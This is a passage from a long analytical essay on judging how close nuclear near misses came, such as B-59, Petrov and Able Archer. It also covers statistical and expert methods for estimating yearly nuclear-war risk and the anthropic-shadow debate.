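| Governments avoided commitments in the most volatile disputes | Too low |
| Commitments provoked many minor crises, and the study includes only crises | Too low |
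| The researcher compared only the most severe cases | Often too low for a major cause, but too high for an unusual cause found in one case |

Europe's alliances before 1914 were partly public, so they may have discouraged challenges that nobody now remembers. The outbreak of war in 1914 therefore probably makes alliances look more dangerous than they were. Germany's plan to seize Liège at the very start of a war, by contrast, was secret. It could not have deterred anyone, so there are no prevented crises to set against the harm it may have done.

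## Judging how close the nuclear near misses came

A *near miss* is an event said to have come close to a disaster that did not occur. Unlike a crisis that never happened, it may leave plenty of documents and witnesses, but historians still have to judge from them how likely the disaster was. The value of the Cuban missile crisis as a warning depends on that judgement.

### What "close" can mean

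People who call an incident close may mean that few safeguards remained, that disaster was probable at the time, or that a small change would have caused it. An incident can be close in one of these senses but not the others.

On 27 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace after collecting air samples near the North Pole. Soviet fighters chased it, and the Alaskan air command sent two F-102 interceptors to escort it home. Because American forces were on alert, the interceptors carried nuclear-tipped missiles. A pilot could physically fire these without anyone else's approval, so the pilots' discipline was almost the only safeguard left. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) includes the episode among its cases of near nuclear use.

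Counting safeguards is little use without knowing how well each one works. A single safeguard that works 999 times in 1,000 leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster, while three independent safeguards that each work half the time leave a 12.5% chance.

A small change is also a poor guide on its own to how close a disaster came. A losing lottery ticket that is wrong by one digit was no more likely to win than any other. Petrov was covering another officer's shift on the night of the Soviet false alarm in 1983, so a different roster would have put someone else on duty. That person might have passed the warning on, but Lewis and colleagues accept that a more senior officer could then have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. As with July 1914, anyone arguing that disaster was close has to trace every link from the change to the disaster.

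*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes the danger in terms of the gap between a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons and its threshold for doing so. War begins when the inclination crosses the threshold. The probability of that depends on how much the inclination varies as well as on the size of the gap, so a narrow gap can still mean a low probability. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some scale and the inclination follows a bell curve. A state whose inclination averages 90 with a standard deviation of 3 has about a 0.04% chance of crossing the threshold, while one that averages 60 with a standard deviation of 30 has about a 9% chance.

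For most purposes, the probability of nuclear war at the time is what matters, but nobody can observe it. The historian Sergey Radchenko points out in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas) that there is no objective measurement of "the brink".

### Three lists of incidents

Lewis and colleagues, writing for the London research institute Chatham House, conclude that the world has been lucky. Tertrais reviews a larger set of incidents in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) and disagrees. Baum and colleagues list the most incidents but take no position on whether the world has been lucky.

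| | Cases | What qualified | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | 13 | Nuclear use nearly occurred through misjudgement or misperception | Luck helped to prevent nuclear use |
| Tertrais | 37 crises and 12 technical incidents | Someone had alleged that the incident was a close call | From "not-so-close" to "very distant" |
| Baum and colleagues | 60 | The incident might have threatened to turn into nuclear war | None given |

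The Chatham House list includes only incidents that looked like near use, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of alarming incidents were really close. Lewis and colleagues left out weapons accidents. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought deliberate hedging by both sides had driven it. But they applied this rule unevenly, because they included the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, when Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to authorize preparations for a nuclear demonstration. Dayan made the proposal deliberately, and Meir, as head of government, stopped it in the ordinary way by refusing.

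Tertrais began with incidents that others had called close. This method is bound to include some weak candidates, so it would not be surprising if most were less alarming than their reputation. Tertrais makes the stronger claim that even the worst incidents were not very close, and that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, responsible and careful.

Baum and colleagues wanted to cover every way a nuclear war could start, and they matched their incidents to 14 scenarios. Their dataset therefore ranges from severe crises to accidents and false alarms. It also includes the Second World War, the only war in which a state has used nuclear weapons. They decline to score how close each incident came to nuclear war because that depends on subtle historical interpretation, and they cite Lewis and colleagues and Tertrais to show how far experts disagree.

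The totals of 13, 49 and 60 are therefore counts of different things. Looking at a single incident in detail helps explain why careful people disagree about how close the near misses came.

### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic. Their crews dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the famous version of the story, Captain Valentin Savitsky wanted to fire the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, prevented a nuclear war by refusing to agree.

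That version goes back to Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept group on board. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* describes about four hours of explosions, temperatures of 45–50°C and men fainting from the bad air. Savitsky could not reach Moscow. He ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that war might already have started. Then he controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not describe anyone refusing to launch. Retellings often add a refusal because, as Lewis and colleagues also report, three senior officers on B-59 had to agree to a launch.

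Arkhipov placed the danger later, after the submarine had surfaced. In a 1997 talk, published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said that American aircraft flew 20–30 metres above the conning tower, shone powerful searchlights and fired their cannon. The light blinded the captain, Savitsky. By the time he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov asked the audience to imagine that Savitsky had instinctively ordered an emergency dive at the first shots. Once they were underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been aiming at them. Arkhipov did not mention any order to prepare the nuclear torpedo, or his own part in calming Savitsky.

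Newer testimony supports parts of both accounts. The National Security Archive (2022) published details from a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade. According to Ketov, after the submarine surfaced, Savitsky called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back.

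B-59's torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko, and its navigator, Viktor Mikhailov, also left recollections, which the historian Serhii Plokhy used in *Nuclear Folly*. The campaigning newspaper Peace News summarizes them. Both say that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still submerged. Leonenko also describes a second order after it surfaced, which Arkhipov stopped when he saw an American destroyer signal an apology by lamp.

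| Witness | Position | Order to prepare the torpedo | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On board, but not on the tower | Yes, while submerged | Savitsky calmed down and consulted two officers |
| Arkhipov | On the tower | Not mentioned | Savitsky was blinded, then saw that he was not under attack |
| Ketov | On another submarine | Yes, after surfacing, but it never reached the torpedo officer | A blocked stairway, and Arkhipov seeing the signal |
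| Leonenko | On board, with the torpedoes | Yes, both times | A change of mind, then a blocked stairway and Arkhipov |

The sources also disagree about simpler facts. Lewis and colleagues say each submarine carried three nuclear torpedoes, while the National Security Archive says each carried one, and a Soviet planning report from September 1962 supports the lower number. Lewis and colleagues also write that Moscow never told the submarines about the American signalling procedure, but according to Peace News, B-59 received it before diving on 25 October. A crew that knew about the signals had less reason to mistake them for an attack.

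Historians have drawn opposite conclusions from this material. Plokhy's *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think* attributes the world's survival to "sheer luck". Savranskaya's *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (2005) concludes that difficult conditions might have led the commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. Voorhees's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea* (2023) finds many contradictions among nine published accounts and concludes that no single man saved the world and that good luck does not explain the peaceful ending. Radchenko agrees with another historian that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small".

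The order to prepare the torpedo is fairly well supported, since Orlov, Ketov, Leonenko and Mikhailov all report it. But their accounts are not fully independent. Ketov, who was not on B-59, gave his interview ten years after Orlov's story became famous. The reported order was also only to prepare the torpedo, not to fire it. The table below uses invented figures to show how two reasonable readers could disagree about the remaining steps.

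| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | Alarmed reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Savitsky decides to fire | 30% | 5% |
| The other officers agree or fail to stop him | 30% | 5% |
| The torpedo works and destroys a ship | 80% | 80% |
| The attack leads to general nuclear war | 30% | 10% |
| **All four** | **about 2%** | **0.02%** |

The readers' estimates differ by at most a factor of six on any one step, but by a factor of about 100 on the result. Even the alarmed reader thinks disaster was unlikely, but a 2% chance of general nuclear war from one submarine on one night would be an enormous risk.

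### Kennedy's estimate

President Kennedy put the danger in October 1962 much higher, at "between one in three and even". Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, gives this as the chance of war with the Soviet Union, but immediately discusses it as the risk of a nuclear exchange. The Belfer Center's *Plokhy's New Cuban Missile Crisis Book* presents it as the odds of nuclear war.

The figure comes from a 1965 biography by Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, who wrote that Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviets would go "all the way to war" in this range. The phrase could mean nuclear war or any war with the Soviet Union. If Kennedy meant any war, and such a war had a 30% chance of becoming nuclear, the chance of nuclear war would have been 10% to 15%.

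The estimate also comes from a loyal adviser's recollection. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, notes that insiders favourable to Kennedy dominated the early writing about the crisis and presented it as a triumph of crisis management. A greater danger made that triumph more impressive. Later historians have given more weight to miscalculation, last-minute compromise and good luck.

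Kennedy also did not know about B-59's nuclear torpedo, which might have raised his estimate. He might have lowered it if he had known how horrified Khrushchev was when Fidel Castro hinted at a nuclear strike, or that on 22 October Moscow had explicitly prohibited the use of the nuclear weapons in Cuba, as the incomplete evidence suggests. His figure is better evidence of how frightened he was than of how likely war was, though his fear may have made war less likely.

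### Able Archer and the fighting of May 2025

When NATO held the Able Archer exercise in November 1983, Soviet intelligence was already running Operation RYAN, a programme to look for signs of a surprise attack. Lewis and colleagues describe several things the Soviets could have noticed, including new procedures for releasing weapons, a move by commanders to wartime headquarters, and a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers during an earlier exercise. On 8 and 9 November, Moscow wrongly told its intelligence officers in London that American bases had gone on alert. There are also indications that the chief of the Soviet General Staff moved to a wartime bunker and put some forces on high alert.

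These are signs of fear, but they do not show that any Soviet leader considered launching an attack. American officials disagreed about how real the fear was. A May 1984 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had not perceived a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Gavin, who is generally sceptical of nuclear alarm, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962.

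A similar disagreement followed four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. President Trump said after the ceasefire that the United States had stopped what could have been "a bad nuclear war". But Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, reports that Pakistani and Indian analysts concluded that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had.

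Perkovich also finds no credible nuclear threats by either country's authoritative leaders in the Kargil War of 1999 or the crisis of 2002, although Lewis and colleagues list both as cases of near nuclear use. These judgements are compatible because Perkovich examines deliberate threats and sets aside accidents and technical failures. A false alarm during a conventional war could endanger both countries even if neither government had made a nuclear threat.

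To judge how serious a verbal threat is, Perkovich asks whether it came from the leader who controls the weapons, whether it made a clear demand, whether the state's losses met its own criteria for nuclear use, and whether the state needed to act at once. The questions for physical moves include whether they were secret, rare and more consistent with an attack than with protecting the weapons. Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024, but Perkovich identifies only one serious episode, in September and October 2022, when Russian forces were retreating in Ukraine.

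American intelligence then put the chance of Russian nuclear use at up to 50%, but only if Russian lines collapsed and Russia's control of Crimea was in doubt. If those conditions had a 20% chance of occurring, the overall chance of nuclear use would have been at most 10%, plus any risk of it happening otherwise. As with Kennedy's estimate, the number means little unless we know which event it refers to.

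### Luck or control

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, later led a European research project on nuclear weapons. CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, a European Commission summary of the project, describes a method for finding cases in which factors beyond human control, such as technical failures and violations of protocol, averted a catastrophe. Pelopidas concludes that the world has avoided unwanted nuclear explosions partly through luck, and not through the perfect success of deterrence.

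Pelopidas and Tertrais disagree partly about what to call the same behaviour. When an officer breaks a rule and prevents a disaster, Pelopidas counts it as luck because the organization did not control what happened, while Tertrais can count it as prudence because a responsible person made a good decision. March and colleagues noticed the same ambiguity in aviation, where each collision a pilot avoids is evidence both that the danger is real and that pilots can handle it.

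The absence of failures does little to settle how close the near misses came. If each of 13 independent incidents had a 99% chance of ending safely, the chance that all of them would is about 88%. If each had a 95% chance, it is about 51%. A record of 13 safe endings is therefore only 1.7 times as likely under the safer system, although the other system is five times as likely to fail in any given incident. The record is much stronger evidence against a system that fails half the time, which would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of producing it.

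It is more informative to ask whether the step that stopped an incident was there for that purpose.

| Incident | What stopped it | Was it there for that purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| 1979: an exercise tape fed a simulated attack into the American warning system | Radar showed no missiles | Yes |
| 1980: a faulty computer chip indicated 2,200 Soviet missiles | Other warning systems detected nothing | Yes |
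| 1962: British and American intelligence received a spy's coded warning of a Soviet attack | The British officer guessed that the Soviets had arrested the spy, and did not report it | No, he was supposed to pass it on |
| 1983: Petrov's false alarm | Petrov distrusted a report of only five missiles | Partly, though protocol required him to relay the warning |
| 1962: B-59, in Ketov's account | A blocked stairway gave Arkhipov time to intervene | No for the stairway, partly for Arkhipov |

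Control, rather than luck, seems to have kept the American incidents of 1979 and 1980 from escalating. Independent sensors exist to catch false alarms, and they did, although in 1980 the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was within a minute of notifying the president. In the case of the spy's warning, a designed safeguard backed up the British officer's improvised one. His decision not to report the warning looks like luck when considered alone, but an American officer also received it and did report it, and his superiors made further checks.

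It also matters whether another officer in Petrov's position would have dismissed the alarm. A former Soviet commander described false alarms in the warning system as frequent. If many duty officers dismissed them, Petrov's decision was less exceptional than it seems, although each false alarm was another chance for someone to mistake it for an attack. Interviews with other officers, records of routine alarms, and realistic drills would be better evidence on this than another account of Petrov's decision.

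### What the record leaves out

Secrecy makes any list of near misses incomplete. In December 1962, B-59's commanders prepared a report on their mission that did not mention the incident, and the story remained secret until a journalist published it in 1995. Lewis and colleagues warn that many more cases may remain unknown. They contrast nuclear weapons with civil aviation, where investigators publish detailed analyses of accidents.

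The gaps are not random, because the United States and Britain release more documents than other nuclear states. Those two countries may therefore look more accident-prone than they are. Of the 13 cases, nine involve the United States or the Soviet Union and its successor, Russia. One involves Britain, one involves Israel, and two involve India and Pakistan. None involves China, France or North Korea, but this does not show that those countries have had no close calls.

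Fuller records could make the past look either more or less dangerous. They might reveal unknown incidents, but they might also show that a familiar story was less serious than it seemed, as happened to some extent with the claim that the Soviet commander in Cuba was free to use nuclear weapons. Dramatic incidents also get more publicity than, for example, an alarm that a junior officer correctly dismissed within two minutes. Radchenko argues that the public wants certainty and excitement, and that historians may exaggerate the danger because warning people seems responsible.

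### How people react to near misses

A near miss can also change how people behave. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who knew a risk had narrowly turned out well were more willing to take a similar risk than people who did not. Their later work with Matthew Cronin found that the effect depends on how people see the event. They tend to relax if they see it as a disaster that did not happen, and to become more careful if they see it as one that almost did.

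Nuclear crises may often be the more frightening kind of near miss. Kalanyos (2026), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, studied the war scare of the early 1980s, including Able Archer and Petrov's false alarm, and found that experiencing nuclear luck can make leaders more cautious. Two episodes from one period cannot show how often this happens. Leaders can learn only from incidents they know about, and the Americans did not know at the time how close B-59 might have come to firing its torpedo.

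Organizations may fix one fault and then run into another. American officials investigated the warning system after the 1979 false alarm, but a faulty chip caused the next major false alarm within a year. A past incident is a poor guide to the present risk if near misses lead to improvements, and the risk may grow with each near miss if they make organizations more confident instead.

### How many of the incidents involved a commitment

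Lewis and colleagues did not choose their 13 Chatham House cases to study commitment. The table sorts them by whether a commitment contributed to the danger.

| Role of a prior commitment | Cases |
|---|---|
| A public demand or threat had made it harder to back down | The Soviet submarines, the stray U-2 and the British bomber alert during the Cuban crisis; possibly Kargil in 1999 and the Kashmir standoff of 2001–2002 |
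| Standing procedures mattered, but no bargaining commitment caused the alarm | The spy's warning in 1962, the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Petrov's alarm in 1983, and a research rocket that Russia mistook for a missile in 1995 |
| No clear commitment | Israel in 1973, Able Archer in 1983 and the failed Soviet coup of 1991 |

At most five of the 13 cases are therefore directly relevant to the claim about commitment, and three of those come from a single crisis. None of them involved both sides binding themselves to courses of action they could no longer abandon.

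Some leaders took care to avoid that position. In October 1962, British prime minister Harold Macmillan did not send bombers to their dispersal bases, and observed that "mobilisation had sometimes caused war". Perkovich notes that governments often keep their nuclear statements vague to avoid commitment traps. Such near misses, like preemptive wars, may be rare because leaders are cautious.

B-59 comes closest to fitting the theory. According to Lewis and colleagues, its orders allowed a nuclear attack without further permission from Moscow if depth charges ruptured the hull or the submarine came under fire on the surface. The Americans did not know this, so the orders could not deter them, and Moscow could not easily change the orders once the submarine had lost contact. But the orders permitted Savitsky to fire without requiring him to, so Arkhipov could still dissuade him.

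## Estimating the risk of a war that has not happened

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Dividing the number of later uses by the number of years gives a yearly risk of 0/81, or zero, which is surely too low. There are better ways to estimate the risk from a record with no events, but they rely heavily on assumptions.

Estimates of this risk affect policy. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, acknowledged that fear of Russian nuclear use partly explained American reluctance to send long-range weapons to Ukraine. He said even a rise in the possibility from 5% to 15% was extremely serious.

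### What 81 quiet years rule out

Suppose the chance of nuclear use is *p* every year and each year is independent of the others. The chance of a year without nuclear use is 1 − *p*, so the chance of 81 such years in a row is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of nuclear use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
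| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

The first three rates imply very different chances of war in the future, but under any of them the absence of war so far would be unsurprising. Even at 2% a year, the chance of going this long without one would be about one in five.

A common shortcut, the *rule of three*, gives an upper limit on the yearly probability of war, *p*. The limit is the value of *p* at which 81 years without a war would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)⁸¹ is close to *e* to the power −81*p*, and *e*⁻³ is about 0.05, so 81*p* must be about 3 and *p* about 3/81, or 3.7%. (Without the approximation it is 3.6%.) For *n* years without a war, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

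Statisticians call this a 95% confidence limit, meaning that at any higher rate, a record like ours would turn up less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below 3.7% also depends on what one believed beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

*Laplace's rule of succession* gives a single estimate instead of a limit, but it has to start by assuming that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Averaged over those rates, the chance of 81 quiet years is 1/82 and the chance of 82 quiet years is 1/83. After 81 quiet years, the chance that the next is also quiet is therefore 1/83 divided by 1/82, which is 82/83. That leaves a 1/83 chance of nuclear use, or about 1.2%.

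The starting belief is hard to defend because it implies an even chance that the risk is above 50% a year. If someone instead started by treating all rates between 0% and 2% as equally likely, their average estimate would be 1%, and the 81 quiet years would lower it only to about 0.7%. That lower figure depends mostly on the range chosen at the start.

The result also depends on which years one counts. Including 1945 as a year in which nuclear use occurred raises Laplace's estimate to 2/84, or 2.4%. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that 1945 tells us much about today, partly because Japan did not know nuclear weapons existed, so the possibility of their use could not have pressured it into surrendering. If one counts only the period when at least two states had nuclear weapons, the count starts in 1949, with the first Soviet test. With 77 years, the upper limit is 3.9% and Laplace's estimate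 is about 1.3%.

### What a constant rate assumes

The risk has almost certainly varied from year to year. Baum and colleagues use a baseball team to illustrate the difference between a long-run rate and the probability of a single event. By 2018 the Cleveland Indians had won the World Series twice in 114 years, a rate of 1.8% a year. Oddsmakers still gave them a 17% chance that year, because the team was good.

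Nuclear risk may be just as uneven. Suppose it was 30% in 1962, a little below the range Kennedy gave, and 0.1% in each of the other 80 years. The chance of getting through all 81 years without a nuclear war would be 0.7 × 0.92, or about 65%. A constant risk of 0.54% a year would give the same result, but that is about five times the risk in an ordinary year and far below the risk in a year like 1962. To estimate next year's risk, a government therefore needs to know whether a serious crisis is likely.

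If the annual risk of nuclear war stays constant at any level above zero, a war is almost certain eventually, but it need not be if the risk is falling. Baum and colleagues mention a 1989 model by Avenhaus and colleagues in which the probability declines each year. If the risk began at 1% a year and halved every ten years, the chance of nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18%. The 81 years without nuclear war are compatible with a falling risk, but also with a rising one, which could result from the increase in nuclear-armed states from two in 1950 to nine now.

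### Building an estimate from incidents

The cryptographer Martin Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Even after 66 tails in a row, the chance of heads was difficult to estimate. Hellman proposes probabilistic risk analysis, which engineers use for systems that rarely fail. It uses evidence from partial failures, such as crises that escalated toward war but stopped short of it.

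Spencer Graves describes a version of this method. The analyst chooses a list of incidents and models the time between them. The analyst then judges how likely an essentially equivalent incident would be to lead to nuclear war and how bad the war would be, and combines these judgements with the frequency of incidents. When a critic called these judgements "rank speculation", Graves replied that refusing to speculate has the same practical effect as assuming the risk is negligible, an assumption he also considered unrealistic speculation.

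Graves has a point, but the method has the same weakness as the B-59 estimates, where modest disagreements about each step multiplied into a large disagreement overall. The following figures are invented.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious crisis begins in a given year | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| The crisis leads to fighting between nuclear-armed states | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| One of them uses a nuclear weapon | 5% | 20% | 40% |
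| **Yearly risk of nuclear use** | **0.01%** | **0.2%** | **1.6%** |

The highest of the three results is 160 times the lowest, but all three are below the 3.7% limit, so the years without a war do not rule any of them out.

If the errors at different steps are unrelated, they partly cancel. Suppose an analyst's estimate for each of three steps is typically wrong by a factor of three. The result would be wrong by a factor of 27 if all the errors went the same way, but typically by a factor closer to seven if they were independent. But an analyst who is too alarmed about one step is probably too alarmed about the others, so the errors cancel less.

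Published estimates have wide ranges too. A 2013 model by Anthony Barrett and colleagues put the yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia at about 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*, which draws on history, expert opinion and forecasts, estimates about 0.38% a year. *What Are the Odds* (2018) uses Bayes' rule to combine three pathways to nuclear war and concludes that the total probability is quite high.

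The fact that no such war has happened is only a weak check on these estimates. As with the 13 Chatham House incidents, it is strong evidence against a very high chance of war in each near miss, but it does little to distinguish between lower chances.

### How far experts disagree

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment held three one-day workshops to find out how closely experts agree about the steps from a crisis to nuclear war. The first dealt with a conflict between the United States and North Korea, and the others with U.S. conflicts with Russia and China. The 36 participants included expert forecasters, nuclear policy specialists and specialists on the countries involved. Each workshop used four imaginary crises set in 2029, and in each crisis 25 people had already died.

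Participants considered five further stages:

1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon.
5. The adversary attacks a US state with a nuclear weapon.

For each crisis, participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next. They could also add routes that skipped stages, such as going straight from the initial crisis to an attack on the United States. They discussed their reasons but kept their numbers private to avoid being influenced by each other's figures.

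The experts' estimates differed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In one of the China scenarios, their estimates of the chance of reaching the last stage differed by about twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once every second, all-out nuclear war would break out after about eleven seconds on average according to one expert's figures, and after more than 2,000 times the present age of the universe according to another's.

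Some of this disagreement again comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. An expert who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance arrives at 1 in 100,000 for the whole sequence, while one who gives each step 1% arrives at 1 in 10 billion. The Carnegie researchers also accept that some of the tiniest estimates probably don't really differ, because anyone who gives odds of 1 in 10 billion or 1 in a quadrillion presumably means that the event is practically impossible. But the estimates still differed by many orders of magnitude when the researchers left out the highest and lowest 15%.

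The workshops found no relationship between people's field and their estimates, although earlier forecasting studies had found that specialists in a subject tend to be more pessimistic than expert forecasters.

Participants also seemed more certain in their numerical estimates than in conversation. Most said that it was very hard to predict how a crisis would escalate. Yet their estimates implied that, if all-out nuclear war did occur, there was on average a 70–75% chance that it would come about by the route each participant thought most likely. They disagreed about which route that was, and between them they picked five to eight different ones for each crisis.

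The researchers conclude that the uncertainty comes from profound disagreement about escalation, which forecasting only reveals. Some of it may still come from the method, because not everyone understood conditional probabilities at first, and some still struggled with them after practising. But lack of practice cannot fully explain the uncertainty. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month, and their answers differed by nearly seven orders of magnitude.

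These estimates also assume a crisis that has already killed 25 people. To turn them into a yearly risk, one would have to multiply them by the frequency of such crises, which is also uncertain.

### Whether survival hides the danger

So far, the years without a nuclear war have counted as evidence that the risk is fairly low. Some people object that we would see this record however dangerous the world was, because a nuclear war would have left nobody to look back on it. The blog post *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) describes this as a reply to the claim that mutually assured destruction kept the peace during the Cold War. On this view, we would have seen deterrence succeed even if it was unreliable.

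The objection is about *survivorship*, the selection effect that occurs when only those who came through a danger are left to record it. For example, a researcher might study ten 100-year-olds who follow a Mediterranean diet and find that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would not have chosen anyone who had died.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, apply this idea to events that could cause human extinction. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of past catastrophes that would have left no one to observe them. Their main examples are natural, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. They say little about nuclear war and note that it is generally difficult to learn about man-made dangers from the distant past.

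Their simplest model has two numbers. *P* is the chance that a catastrophe happens during some period, and *Q* is the chance that humanity survives it. Suppose *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%. Out of 100 planets, 50 have a catastrophe, and people survive on 5 of those. People also survive on the 50 planets without one, so 5 of the 55 inhabited planets, or about 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. If the survivors pooled their histories to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, they would get 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

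The gap is larger for deadlier catastrophes. If *Q* is zero, no surviving planet has a catastrophe in its past, whatever *P* is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events that would certainly wipe out humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

### Why survival may still be good evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues that it leaves out half of the evidence, because long survival is also a sign that catastrophes are rare. Once we account for that, the two effects cancel, and the historical frequency is a reasonable guide.

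Suppose a planet has had one supervolcanic eruption in eleven periods, and its people survived it. As before, each eruption has a 10% chance of leaving survivors. We compare two possible eruption rates, 50% and 1 in 11 per period.

| Evidence | Which rate it favours | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven periods | 1 in 11 | 281 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 50% | 3.9 to 1 |
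| Both together | 1 in 11 | 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among planets where life survives, one eruption in eleven periods is what we would expect if the true rate were 50%. But at that rate, life would hardly ever survive for eleven periods, as the first row shows. The combined ratio, 281 divided by 3.9, is the same as when testing whether a coin is fair after getting one head in eleven tosses.

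Once we know how many eruptions occurred, the chance that none was fatal depends only on how deadly eruptions are. With one eruption, that chance is 10% whether eruptions are common or rare. Learning that none was fatal therefore doesn't change our estimate of how often eruptions happen.

Thomas also imagines Jill, an observer on Mars who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. Jill can clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. The only relevant difference is that Jack could not have been there to observe a fatal eruption, and Thomas argues that this should not change what Jack concludes from those facts.

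In the diet example, survivorship misled the researcher because of how the sample was chosen. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all had lived to 100, that would have been good evidence for their diet. So the question is whether humanity is more like the centenarians or the young people.

### Two rates compared

The same disagreement applies directly to the 81 years without nuclear war. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is either 0.1% or 2%, and both seem equally likely at first. The chance of 81 years without one is 92% at the lower rate and 19% at the higher rate, so ordinary updating favours the lower rate by 4.7 to 1.

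Now suppose we treat our own existence as given and ask how likely a randomly chosen living person would be to find a quiet history. Let *s* be the share of people who would still be alive after a nuclear war, and *c* the chance of 81 quiet years. The chance that such a person sees a quiet record is:

***c* / (*c* + *s*(1 − *c*))**

If a war would have left half of the observers, the share of remaining observers who see a quiet record is 96% at the lower rate and 33% at the higher one, a ratio of 2.9 to 1. If a war would have left nobody, every observer sees a quiet record at either rate. The ratio is then 1 to 1, so 81 years without a war provide no evidence about which rate is correct.

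| Share of observers left by a war | Ratio in favour of 0.1% | Average yearly risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the same as ordinary updating) | 4.7 to 1 | 0.43% |
| 90% | 4.4 to 1 | 0.45% |
| 50% | 2.9 to 1 | 0.58% |
| 5% | 1.2 to 1 | 0.96% |
| Nobody | 1 to 1 | 1.05% |

In this example, the choice of method changes the final estimate by a factor of at most about 2.4, which is small compared with the disagreements in the Carnegie workshops.

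### Why the method is disputed

Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropics made easy?* attributes much of the confusion to how people phrase the problem. Anyone discussing the Cold War must have survived it, however dangerous it was. But this only means that survival is certain given that the discussion is taking place, and survival can still be evidence about the danger. Armstrong asked seven people whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. Five said no, which he considers wrong, though he admits he believed it himself until a few months earlier.

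One commenter framed the problem differently and concluded that survival should not change anyone's estimate of the risk, because anyone living after the Cold War was certain to find that they had survived. Another replied that people already know they survived, so they cannot learn it now, and should instead compare what they would believe with and without the information that humanity survived.

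Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses Russian roulette to test the idea that survival is no evidence. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If survival is no evidence, you should have no preference between the guns when asked to play again. But if you keep the same gun, your chance of surviving both rounds is about 50%, while if you switch, it is about 1 in 1,000, because one of the two shots must come from the dangerous gun. A commenter who had defended the opposite view largely conceded after reading this argument, though he remained uncomfortable treating non-existence as something we could have observed.

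The best defence of the anthropic shadow assumes that there are many inhabited worlds. If there are enough of them, some will have a quiet history even if nuclear war is very likely. The existence of people who can wonder about that history is then unsurprising, whatever the probability of war. Reed (2022) argues along these lines in *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, assuming that many versions of Earth exist, that nuclear war would reduce the population by 95%, and that half of the versions have had one. About 95% of the people alive today would then live on an Earth without a nuclear war, and would be wrong to infer from this that the risk had been low.

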